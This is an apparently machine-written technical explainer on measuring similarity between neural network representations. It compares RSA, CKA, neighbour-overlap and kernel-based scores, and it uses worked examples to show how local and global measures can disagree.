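# Local versus global geometry in comparing neural network representations

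## What is compared when two networks are compared

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, in a series of layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors that a network assigns to a set of inputs at a chosen layer make up its representation of those inputs. Researchers compare representations to find out whether networks that differ in size, design or training data organise the same inputs in the same way. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists studies that used such comparisons to track learning during training, to examine the effects of width and depth, and to check how well one network has absorbed the knowledge of another. Comparing outputs is a separate task, because two classifiers can give the same answers and still have quite different representations.

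The survey covers more than thirty measures of representational similarity. Researchers often sort them into local measures, which are based on each input's nearest neighbours, and global measures, which are based on all pairs of inputs. A local and a global measure can give opposite answers about the same two networks.

### Rows that match and columns that do not

Suppose someone feeds the same 1,000 photographs to two vision networks and wants to know whether the networks arrange them similarly. The chosen layer has 768 neurons in the first network and 1,024 in the second. This gives two tables, $X$ with 1,000 rows and 768 columns, and $Y$ with 1,000 rows and 1,024 columns. Row $i$ of each is the vector for photograph $i$. The photographs are the evaluation set (called the "gallery" in some papers), and $n$ is their number, here 1,000.

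The two networks can receive different kinds of input, as long as the rows pair up. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares vision networks with language networks using images from Wikipedia and their captions, so row $i$ corresponds to an image in one table and its caption in the other.

The tables cannot be compared column by column, because column 5 of $X$ does not correspond to column 5 of $Y$. Here they do not even have the same number of columns, but equal widths would not help much. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest case, in which the neurons of one network are listed in a different order. The network is unchanged, but subtracting the new table from the old one almost always leaves a large difference. Rotating the vectors creates the same problem. If the next layer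 multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a matching change to that matrix cancels any rotation, and the network's output stays exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs to arrive at the same axes.

Neuroscientists ran into this earlier, when they tried to match the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed a way around it, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, later called the "representational dissimilarity trick". One first works out how the inputs relate to one another inside each system, and then compares those relations. Nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which. (There are other ways out, such as searching for the rotation that best lines up the two tables and measuring what is left over.)

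In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) recommended that a similarity measure ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map, which is a reason to ignore all such maps. But they proved that a measure that does so gives the same score to every representation of full rank once a layer has at least as many neurons as the evaluation set has inputs. The second network above, with 1,024 neurons and 1,000 photographs, meets this condition. They also pointed out that stretching some directions more than others changes how a network trains, so the stretch is a real property of the representation.

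### The scores and their formulas

The first way to record relations is the dissimilarity matrix, usually abbreviated RDM:

$$D_X(i,j) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of a network's distance matrix is the distance between its vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$. The matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so $n = 1{,}000$ photographs give $n(n-1)/2 = 499{,}500$ separate distances, whatever the width of the layer.

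Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lines up those distances from the two networks and correlates them:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D_X(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{D_Y(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

A high value means that pairs far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other. With Pearson correlation, the score reaches 1 only if the distances in one network are a linear function of the distances in the other. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the distances instead, and reaches 1 whenever the two rankings match. Spearman is the usual choice because, according to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (preprint, October 2026), it doesn't require assuming a linear relation between the two distance scales.

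Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities in place of distances. The Gram matrix holds the inner product of every pair of vectors:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j \rangle$$

A large entry means that two inputs have long vectors pointing in similar directions. These values depend on where the origin lies, which is arbitrary, so CKA first subtracts the average vector of the evaluation set from every row. In matrix form,

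$$K_c = HKH, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. After centring, a positive entry means that two inputs lie on the same side of the average and a negative entry that they lie on opposite sides. With $L_c$ for the centred Gram matrix of the second network, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_c)_{ij}\,(L_c)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(K_c)_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(L_c)_{ij}^2}}$$

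This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one centred matrix is a positive multiple of the other. "Linear" refers to the plain inner product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel, which can give small distances more weight, and got similar results in most of their experiments. Klabunde and colleagues cite recent recommendations to use a debiased version of the formula, especially when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

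RSA and CKA start from the same information. The squared distance between a network's representations of two inputs is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$, where $K$ is the network's Gram matrix. *The Geometry of Updates* (preprint, June 2026) uses this identity to prove that RSA with Euclidean distances depends only on the two networks' Gram matrices. The two scores differ in how they weight the pairs of inputs, which the next section covers.

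Neighbour overlap throws most of this information away. For each input $i$, let $P_i$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network and $Q_i$ the same in the second. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}|P_i\cap Q_i|$$

The abbreviation stands for mutual k-nearest neighbours. The score is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. At $k=10$, a score of 0.3 means that, on average, three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other.

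Some papers use the Jaccard variant, which divides by the size of the union of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Jaccard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|P_i\cap Q_i|}{|P_i\cup Q_i|}$$

The Jaccard variant divides the number of neighbours shared by both networks by the number found in at least one of them, which gives lower scores. If an input keeps five of its ten neighbours, the first formula gives 0.5 and the Jaccard variant gives 5/15, or 0.33. Scores from papers that use different versions are therefore not comparable, and the versions are easy to mix up. For example, Huh and colleagues call their score "intersection over union" in one of their tables, but their formula divides by $k$.

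### What each score ignores

With Euclidean distance, all of these scores stay the same when you rotate a representation, reorder its neurons, scale it uniformly or shift all its points together. Stretching it along a single direction can change any of the scores, because it changes the distances between points and can change which points are nearest neighbors.

The choice of distance affects which transformations can change the comparison. Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally built their matrices from the correlation between two activity patterns. Correlation subtracts each vector's own mean across the neurons, and a rotation alters that mean, so this form of RSA is sensitive to rotation. Neighbour overlap often uses cosine similarity, which depends on the origin, so shifting all the vectors can change the neighbours. Huh and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1, so cosine and Euclidean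 distance give the same neighbours.

A bigger difference between the scores appears under a monotone distortion, which changes distances but keeps their order. For example, network A has one neuron and places four images on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Network B has three neurons and places the same images at $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,\sqrt2,0)$ and $(1,\sqrt2,2)$, so the line becomes a staircase with a right-angle turn at each of the two middle images. By Pythagoras, each distance in B is the square root of the same distance in A, so the six values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 become 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2, 2.45 and 2.65. Because their order is unchanged, neighbour overlap is exactly 1 at every $k$, and so is Spearman RSA. Pearson RSA and linear CKA drop only slightly, to 0.99 and 0.96.

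Neighbour overlap ignores much more than Spearman RSA does. Spearman RSA ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs together, whereas neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances from each input separately. The distances can therefore be distorted differently for each input, as long as that order is preserved. Reordering the neighbours within a neighbourhood does not change the overlap either, nor does rearranging the inputs outside it.

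### Two distinctions in one contrast

CKA is commonly described as a global measure and neighbour overlap as a local one. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), a January preprint, introduces its scores this way. The description is accurate, but it combines two separate differences, which You, Jang and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a September preprint.

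Similarity scores differ in scale and in what information they use from each pair of inputs. A local score counts only near pairs, while a global score covers the whole evaluation set. Neighbour overlap compares relational structure, meaning which inputs are linked to which, and ignores the length of the links. CKA compares metric geometry, meaning the numerical similarities themselves. Either kind of information can be used in a local or a global score.

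In an appendix, Huh and colleagues get from CKA to neighbour overlap in two steps, one for each difference between them. The CKA formula sums products over all pairs of inputs $i$ and $j$. The first step keeps only the pairs in which $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both networks. After normalising again, this gives a score they call CKNNA, which is local but still uses the numerical similarities. When $k$ grows to cover the whole set, CKNNA becomes CKA again. The second step replaces each remaining product by 1, which leaves a count of shared neighbours, equal to neighbour overlap up to a constant.

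*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (preprint, October 2026) introduces a local version of RSA called neighbourhood-weighted RSA. It keeps a pair of inputs only if one is among the other's $k$ nearest in at least one of the networks, then correlates distances as usual. Two synthetic examples show how much the local and ordinary scores can differ, even though both correlate distances. In the first, the inputs fall into classes, and the two networks agree exactly on the layout inside each class but arrange the class centres differently. The local score is 1.00 up to $k=3$, and ordinary RSA is 0.14. In the second, the networks agree on the class centres, but the members of each class swap positions between networks. The local score at $k=1$ is −0.16, and ordinary RSA is 0.93.

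The remaining kind of score is global and purely relational. You and colleagues build one from the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links of least total length that connects all $n$ inputs, and measure the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. They call the tree global because its links together span the whole set, although most of them are short. For example, suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three, so neighbour links with $k=2$ never cross the gap. The tree has to cross it, and does so between 2 and 8. The score still does not register every long distance, and You and colleagues note that the tree does not capture the full global geometry.

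| | Relational structure (who is linked) | Metric geometry (how far apart) |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** (near pairs) | Neighbour overlap and its Jaccard variant | Neighbourhood-weighted RSA, CKNNA |
| **Global** (whole evaluation set) | Shared links of the minimum spanning trees | RSA, linear CKA |

RSA with Spearman correlation fits the table least well, because it falls somewhere between the two columns. You et al. group RSA with the metric measures because it starts from numerical dissimilarities, but the Spearman form keeps only their order, as in the staircase example.

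CKA and neighbour overlap differ on both dimensions of the table. If two networks score low on CKA and high on neighbour overlap, they may represent the relations among nearby inputs similarly but those among distant inputs differently. Or they may group inputs the same way, near and far, but place them at different distances. The two scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

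### Why the choice of score matters

Huh and colleagues use such numbers to argue for a large claim, that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Their evidence from 78 vision networks is neighbour overlap with $k=10$ on 1,000 photographs of places, which is nearly the case described above. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They switched because they considered CKA too strict for the purpose, since it may not matter much precisely how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That argument is reasonable, although they switched after seeing the weak CKA result. In their favour, when they ranked pairs of vision networks by several different measures, most of the rankings agreed closely.

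The choice of measure has mattered more in comparisons between vision and language models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbic (2026) corrected the scores for chance agreement and concluded that the evidence for convergence depends on whether convergence is measured globally or locally. You et al. reply that the global and local measures differed both in scale and in how they treat distances, so either difference could explain the result.

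## Theory: why distance matrices and kernel alignment miss differences among near neighbours

The scores can contradict one another even with only nine inputs on a line. Network X has a single neuron and places the inputs in three clusters, P, Q and R, which start at 0, 20 and 60. Each cluster has three members, a, b and c, at offsets 0, 1 and 3 from its start. Network W keeps the same cluster starts but swaps the offsets of b and c in every cluster. Network Z keeps the original offsets but swaps the starts of Q and R.

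| | P (a, b, c) | Q (a, b, c) | R (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 1, 3 | 20, 21, 23 | 60, 61, 63 |
| **W** | 0, 3, 1 | 20, 23, 21 | 60, 63, 61 |
| **Z** | 0, 1, 3 | 60, 61, 63 | 20, 21, 23 |

In X, the nearest neighbours of a, b and c are b, a and b. In W they are c, c and a. Not one input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour overlap between X and W at $k=1$ is 0. Between X and Z it is 1, because every cluster moved as a unit. (The value depends on $k$. At $k=2$ the overlap between X and W is already 1, and the next section explains why.)

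RSA and CKA give the opposite result. Pearson RSA is 0.995 between X and W and 0.15 between X and Z. Linear CKA is 0.996 and 0.02 for the same pairs.

Both verdicts are right, but for different uses. Someone who uses a network to look up the item most similar to a given one would find Z a perfect substitute for X and W useless. The reverse is true for someone who wants to know which categories resemble each other.

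### What each pair adds to RSA

Write $d_{ij}$ and $d'_{ij}$ for the distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two networks, and $m$ and $m'$ for the mean distances. Pearson RSA is

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-m)(d'_{ij}-m')}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-m)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d'_{ij}-m')^2}}$$

so each pair adds the product of its two deviations from the mean. X, W and Z all occupy the same nine positions with different labels. They therefore share the same 36 distances, with a mean of 30.5.

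Very small distances count in RSA as well as large ones, because both are far from the mean, though people often describe RSA as if only large distances count. Members a and b of any cluster are 1 apart in X and 3 apart in W, and they add $(1-30.5)(3-30.5)=811$ to the numerator. The first members of P and R, which are 60 apart in both, add $29.5^2=870$, hardly more. Pairs at middling distances, near 20 and 40, add the least. The nine pairs inside clusters are a quarter of all pairs and supply 43% of the numerator for X and W. For X and Z, the score is above zero only because these nine pairs add 7,316, while the pairs between clusters together subtract 4,735.

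What barely counts is the order of the near pairs among themselves. When $m=m'$, each product expands to

$$(d-m)(d'-m) = m^2 - m(d+d') + dd'$$

W has the same near distances as X, but they belong to different pairs. The first two terms therefore have the same total over the near pairs, and only the $dd'$ terms change. Here $m^2$ is 930 and $dd'$ is at most 9. The pairs inside clusters add 7,316 to the numerator when X is compared with itself and 7,304 when X is compared with W. The RSA score thus depends heavily on whether a, b and c are close together in both networks, but hardly at all on whether the same ones are closest to each other.

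In realistic evaluation sets the near pairs are also rare. With $n=1{,}024$ and $k=10$, the setting that Huh and colleagues used for vision and language models, 10,240 of the 1,047,552 ordered pairs link an input to one of its neighbours, or about 1%. Pearson correlation is the average product of the standardised distances, so if all of these links lie three standard deviations below the mean distance in both networks, they add about $0.01\times 9=0.09$ to the score. If the standardised lengths of the links have a standard deviation of 0.3, completely scrambling their order lowers the score by about $0.01\times 0.3^2$, which is less than 0.001.

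Switching to Spearman correlation does not help much. If the distances between near neighbours are the shortest 1% of all distances, scrambling them among themselves cannot move any rank by more than 1% of the full ranking.

### How CKA weights the same distances

CKA works with inner products, but the identity from the first section, which gives a squared distance as $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, lets one rewrite it in terms of distances. The first term is the same all along row $i$ and the second all down column $j$, and double-centring (multiplying by $H$ on both sides, which subtracts row and column means) removes both. With $D^{(2)}$ for the table of squared distances, this leaves

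$$K_c = HKH = -\tfrac12\,H D^{(2)} H$$

CKA is therefore the cosine between two double-centred tables of squared distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes such a centring step. The preprint *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same connection in a variant of CKA that measures a distance between the centred matrices instead of their cosine.

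The remaining differences between RSA and CKA are in how they weight pairs. Ordinary RSA subtracts the overall mean from every distance. CKA squares the distances and then subtracts a mean for each row and each column, so a pair's weight depends on where it lies relative to the average of the evaluation set. In X the average position is 28. Members a and b are at −8 and −7 relative to this average in cluster Q, and at 32 and 33 in cluster R. The products of these positions, 56 and 1,056, are the pairs' entries in the centred Gram matrix. CKA multiplies them by the matching entries for W, so the pair in R adds about 530 times as much to CKA as the pair in Q. RSA weights the two pairs equally because their distances are the same.

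A second form of CKA shows where the weight goes in general. One can split a centred Gram matrix into perpendicular directions of variation, the principal components:

$$K_c = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}, \qquad L_c = \sum_j \mu_j\, v_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of $n$ numbers of total length 1, which gives the positions of the inputs along one direction, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance in that direction. The inner product of $u_iu_i^{\top}$ and $v_jv_j^{\top}$ is $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$. Putting both sums into the CKA formula gives the version in Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*:

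$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The CKA formula compares every direction in one network with every direction in the other and weights each match by the product of the two eigenvalues. Suppose each network has two directions, and the first has ten times the variance of the second. If the first directions match perfectly and the second directions don't match at all, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If only the second directions match, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

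Whenever the inputs form well-separated groups, differences among near neighbours tend to lie in directions with little variance. X has only one direction, so its CKA with another one-neuron network is the squared correlation between the points' positions in the two networks, but its variance can be split in the same way. The clusters' positions account for 99.75% of the variance, and the offsets inside the clusters, which determine every point's nearest neighbour, account for 0.25%.

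*Dogs aren't Cars*, an abstract from a 2026 workshop challenge on representational alignment, describes this pattern in real vision networks. When the images spanned many categories, agreement on categories dominated CKA, and the lowest-capacity networks in the pool scored as most similar. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the category signal and revealed disagreements between architectures. The abstract's explanation is that small networks can encode little besides the category signal, which is plausible, though an abstract is weak evidence for it.

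*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compares pairs of identical image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9 near the output. The paper also scores each image separately, by the cosine between its rows in the two networks' Gram matrices. Most images scored high, but about 710 fell below 0.85. Images with lower scores shared fewer nearest neighbours across the two networks, and the networks' predictions disagreed on most of the low-scoring images. A high average can therefore hide a minority of inputs whose neighbours differ between the networks, and the difference can matter for what the networks do.

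### When a few inputs decide the score

The product of eigenvalues also gives a few inputs with very long vectors a great deal of influence. This came up in practice before the current debate about local and global scores. Researchers had noticed that in very deep or wide image classifiers, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations according to linear CKA, which they called the block structure. The block in one trained network did not resemble the block in another that differed only in its random starting weights.

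Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small group of images. In the block's layers, most images had small values along the first principal component, but some had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had similar backgrounds, blue in one network and white in another with the same design but different starting weights. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images when computing CKA removed the block in all three training runs of one network design, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough. The eigenvalue form explains this, because when the first component carries nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two first components, and here a handful of images set the direction of both.

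The dominant images really do produce activations with unusually large norms, so they are not an artefact of CKA. But a reader would have thought the heatmaps described the whole test set, when they described a few images.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, turned the observation into a theorem. Take a centred representation $X$, keep a subset $S$ of the inputs in place, and push all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy tends to

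$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average vector, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the mean squared length of all the vectors. PR is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the representation effectively uses. It equals 5 if five directions have equal variance and the rest have none.

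If $S$ contains one input, $\rho$ is $1/n$ and the result covers a single outlier, since moving all the other inputs away from a point is equivalent to moving that point away from them. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a point of typical length, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. The same move can change all of the outlier's neighbours, and it removes the outlier from other inputs' neighbour lists. If the outlier was in an average number of those lists, neighbour overlap falls by at most $2/n$, or 0.0002.

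The displacement need not affect what the network computes either. The next layer can ignore it if that layer's weights are perpendicular to its direction, and Davari and colleagues also show that a whole class can be moved away from another while the same classifier separates them with the same margin. The limit assumes an enormous displacement, and the theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks differ in this way, though the block structure is one natural case. The paper also cites earlier work by Ding and colleagues on the opposite failure, in which removing low-variance directions from a representation hardly changed CKA even when it made the representation much less useful to a classifier.

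The debiased formula later came into wider use. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard formula approaches 1 even for random, unrelated matrices when there are many neurons per input, which is common in brain recordings. The debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects this inflation but keeps the weighting by eigenvalues. Nguyen and colleagues had already used an unbiased estimator and still found the block structure.

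### Attempts to make the kernel local

The other line of work changed the kernel, meaning the function that turns two vectors into a similarity. The usual alternative to the inner product is the Gaussian kernel:

$$G_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ is a length, usually given as a fraction of the median distance in the evaluation set. Two inputs much closer together than $\sigma$ have a similarity near 1, while inputs several bandwidths or more apart have a similarity near 0. In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, Williams (2025) explains that CKA with this kernel behaves like CKA on a transformed distance that rises and then levels off, with the bandwidth setting how soon it levels off. A small $\sigma$ should therefore reduce the weight on distant pairs, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*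 describes small-bandwidth CKA as a score that emphasises local structure.

At the other extreme, when $\sigma$ is large compared with every distance, the Gaussian kernel no longer emphasises near neighbours. The exponential is then approximately $1 - \lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves a multiple of the double-centred squared distances, and therefore of $K_c$. Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA in this way. A follow-up, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (preprint, July 2026), puts the error at order $1/\sigma^2$. It uses the largest distance divided by the median distance as a rough guide to where near-linear behaviour begins. For X this ratio is 63/30, so at bandwidths of about 2.1 median distances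 or more, the Gaussian kernel adds little to the plain inner product.

Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the two kernels, and most later work used the linear one. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, point out that the theorem predicts such agreement when nobody has tuned the bandwidth, so the similar results do not show that a properly local kernel would have agreed with the linear one.

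A very small bandwidth causes a different problem. As $\sigma$ shrinks, every off-diagonal entry goes to 0 while the diagonal stays at 1, because each input has distance 0 to itself. In the limit, both kernel matrices become the identity matrix, and the uncorrected CKA between them is exactly 1 for any two networks. For X and W, uncorrected CKA is 0.99 at $\sigma=0.5$, 0.75 at $\sigma=1.25$, and 0.996 in the limit of large $\sigma$. Even 0.75 could still be read as good agreement, although the two networks have no nearest neighbour in common. Most of that score comes from the diagonal. The debiased formula leaves the diagonal out and gives −0.04 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.20 at $\sigma=1.25$, so it is the better choice for small bandwidths.

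Choosing the bandwidth is also difficult because the same setting has to work for every data set. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses $\sigma=0.2$ for its local measure and linear CKA for its global one. In X, 0.2 of the median distance is 6, which is longer than any gap inside a cluster, and the score of X and W is back above 0.99. In other data the same setting can be too small. If an input's nearest neighbour lies at 0.6 of the median distance, the kernel value for that pair is only 0.011, and the diagonal dominates the kernel matrix. The local measure is also noisier. Linear CKA was stable on samples of 10,000 images, while the score at $\sigma=0.2$ still varied slightly more between samples of 30,000.

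The alternative is to choose the near pairs by rank, as neighbour overlap does, and keep their numerical similarities. Huh and colleagues' CKNNA, which the first section described in words, does this with a mask. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both networks and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}, \qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,(K_c)_{ij}\,(L_c)_{ij}$$

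In $A(K,K)$ and $A(L,L)$, both sets of neighbours come from the same network, so all $k$ neighbours of each input count. X and W share no neighbours at $k=1$, so the numerator and the score are both 0.

However, CKNNA can be low because of the global layout, even when two networks agree on nearest neighbours. The mask selects near pairs, but the entries of $K_c$ still depend on each input's position relative to the average of the whole evaluation set. X and Z have the same nearest neighbours at identical distances, yet their CKNNA at $k=1$ is 0.37 because Q and R lie at different distances from the average in the two networks.

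Islam and colleagues avoid this by building a kernel out of each input's own surroundings, which they call manifold-approximated kernel alignment. (A manifold here is a curved surface of few dimensions on which the data are assumed to lie.) They borrow the kernel from UMAP, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions:

$$M_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-r_i}{s_i}\right)\ \text{ if } j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i, \qquad M_{ij}=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

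Here $r_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has weight 1 and the weights decrease with distance. The scale $s_i$ replaces the bandwidth, and the method sets it separately for each input so that every row has the same sum. Inputs in dense and sparse regions then count equally, and a single outlier cannot dominate. The matrix is not symmetric, since $i$ can be a neighbour of $j$ without the reverse, and the method subtracts only the row means before taking the cosine. Because all rows have the same sum, this subtracts a constant from $\sum_{ij}M_{ij}M'_{ij}$, where $M'$ is the second network's kernel, so only links that both networks share can raise the score.

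An intermediate version, kCKA, applies the Gaussian kernel only to each input's $k$ nearest neighbours and sets $\sigma$ to the median of the remaining distances. Both methods require choosing $k$ instead of the bandwidth.

The table gives the scores for the nine-point example, using each score's standard formula unless it says otherwise.

| Score | X and W (neighbours differ) | X and Z (clusters swapped) |
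|---|---|---|
| Pearson RSA | 0.995 | 0.15 |
| Linear CKA | 0.996 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian CKA, $\sigma=1.25$ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian CKA, $\sigma=1.25$, debiased | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| CKNNA, $k=1$ | 0 | 0.37 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 0 | 1 |

### Distances that change but keep their order

The low CKA scores so far came from moving clusters around. A monotone distortion can also lower CKA, even though nothing changes places. The staircase in the first section was a mild example, with a CKA of 0.96. Every strictly increasing distortion preserves neighbour sets, but not necessarily a high CKA.

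Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, an October preprint, give a family of distortions that runs from no effect to an extreme one. Start from vectors of length 1 and replace each squared distance $D$ with $2-2e^{-\beta D/2}$. This is the Gaussian kernel again, with $\sigma^2=1/\beta$, except that it now describes how a second network arranges the inputs. For small $\beta$, the CKA between the two networks is close to 1. As $\beta$ grows, all inputs in the second network move towards being equally far from one another. Their order survives in ever smaller differences, and CKA tends to

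$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n-1}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of the first network. With 1,024 inputs and a participation ratio of 10, that is 0.10, while neighbour overlap and Spearman RSA both stay at 1.

A real network could go only a limited way in this direction. The distorted arrangement needs about as many dimensions as there are inputs, so a layer with 768 neurons cannot hold it exactly for 1,024 inputs. Shi and colleagues note that earlier uniqueness results rule out such a gap for dense samples in a common low dimension, where the order of the distances nearly determines the distances.

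Two real networks will differ by a distortion and also by some actual disagreement about which inputs are closer. Proposition 3 of the same preprint separates the two effects. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the tables of squared distances in networks A and B, and write

$$D_B = \varphi(D_A) + R$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function applied to every distance, and $R$ contains an independent random error for each pair, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Then, as the number of inputs grows,

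$$\mathrm{CKA}(D_A,D_B)\ \approx\ \frac{\mathrm{CKA}\big(D_A,\varphi(D_A)\big)}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2/S^2}}, \qquad S^2=\frac{\lVert H\varphi(D_A)H\rVert_F^2}{n(n-1)}$$

Here the CKA of two distance tables is their cosine similarity after double-centring, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, so $S$ measures the overall spread of the distances. CKA equals the value it would have under the distortion alone, divided by a factor that grows with the errors relative to that spread.

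The distortion $\varphi$ and the errors affect CKA by very different amounts. The distortion affects CKA directly, even if the networks agree on the order of every distance. The errors affect it only through the square of their ratio to the spread $S$, so errors a tenth as large as $S$ lower CKA by only 0.5%. Errors of that size can still replace most of an input's ten nearest neighbours if many other inputs lie only slightly further away. Neighbour overlap, by contrast, does not depend on $\varphi$, but only on how many inputs the errors move across the edge of the neighbourhood.

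The formula makes a strong assumption, that errors are independent. If a network places a single input differently, all $n-1$ of that input's distances change together, so the errors in trained networks are bound to be correlated. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding what CKA responds to than for predicting its value. When two networks have low CKA but high neighbour overlap, it suggests fitting the best increasing function from one set of distances to the other and checking how much disagreement remains.

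## Theory: what the neighbourhood size k measures

Neighbour overlap has a setting that RSA and linear CKA lack, the number of neighbours $k$. A larger $k$ includes more distant inputs, but the nine-point example shows that raising it doesn't gradually turn a local measure into a global one. In that example, network W swaps two members inside every cluster of network X, and network Z swaps two whole clusters.

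| Neighbour overlap | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and W (neighbours differ) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Z (clusters swapped) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance level | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

At $k=1$, as the previous section showed, the swap in W changes the score but the swap in Z does not. At $k=5$, an input's neighbourhood consists of its two cluster mates and all of the nearest other cluster. For members of P, that cluster is Q in X and R in Z, so X and Z share only the two cluster mates, and the overlap is 2/5. At $k=8$, all the other inputs are neighbours, so any two networks score 1.

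In the column for $k=2$, the neighbourhood is exactly the rest of the cluster, which both W and Z leave intact, so the score detects neither change. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, construct the same two failures with clusters of any size. Whenever $k$ is one less than the cluster size, shuffling the points inside a cluster or moving a whole cluster leaves the overlap at 1.

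Each value of $k$ therefore tests one scale, namely which inputs fall inside a boundary of that size around each input.

### Chance, and the farthest inputs

Shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks makes an input's $k$ neighbours in the second network a random draw from the $n-1$ other inputs. Each of them is also a neighbour in the first network with probability $k/(n-1)$, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$ for any networks or layers. At $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ this is 0.0098, and about nine inputs in ten have no neighbour in common between the two networks.

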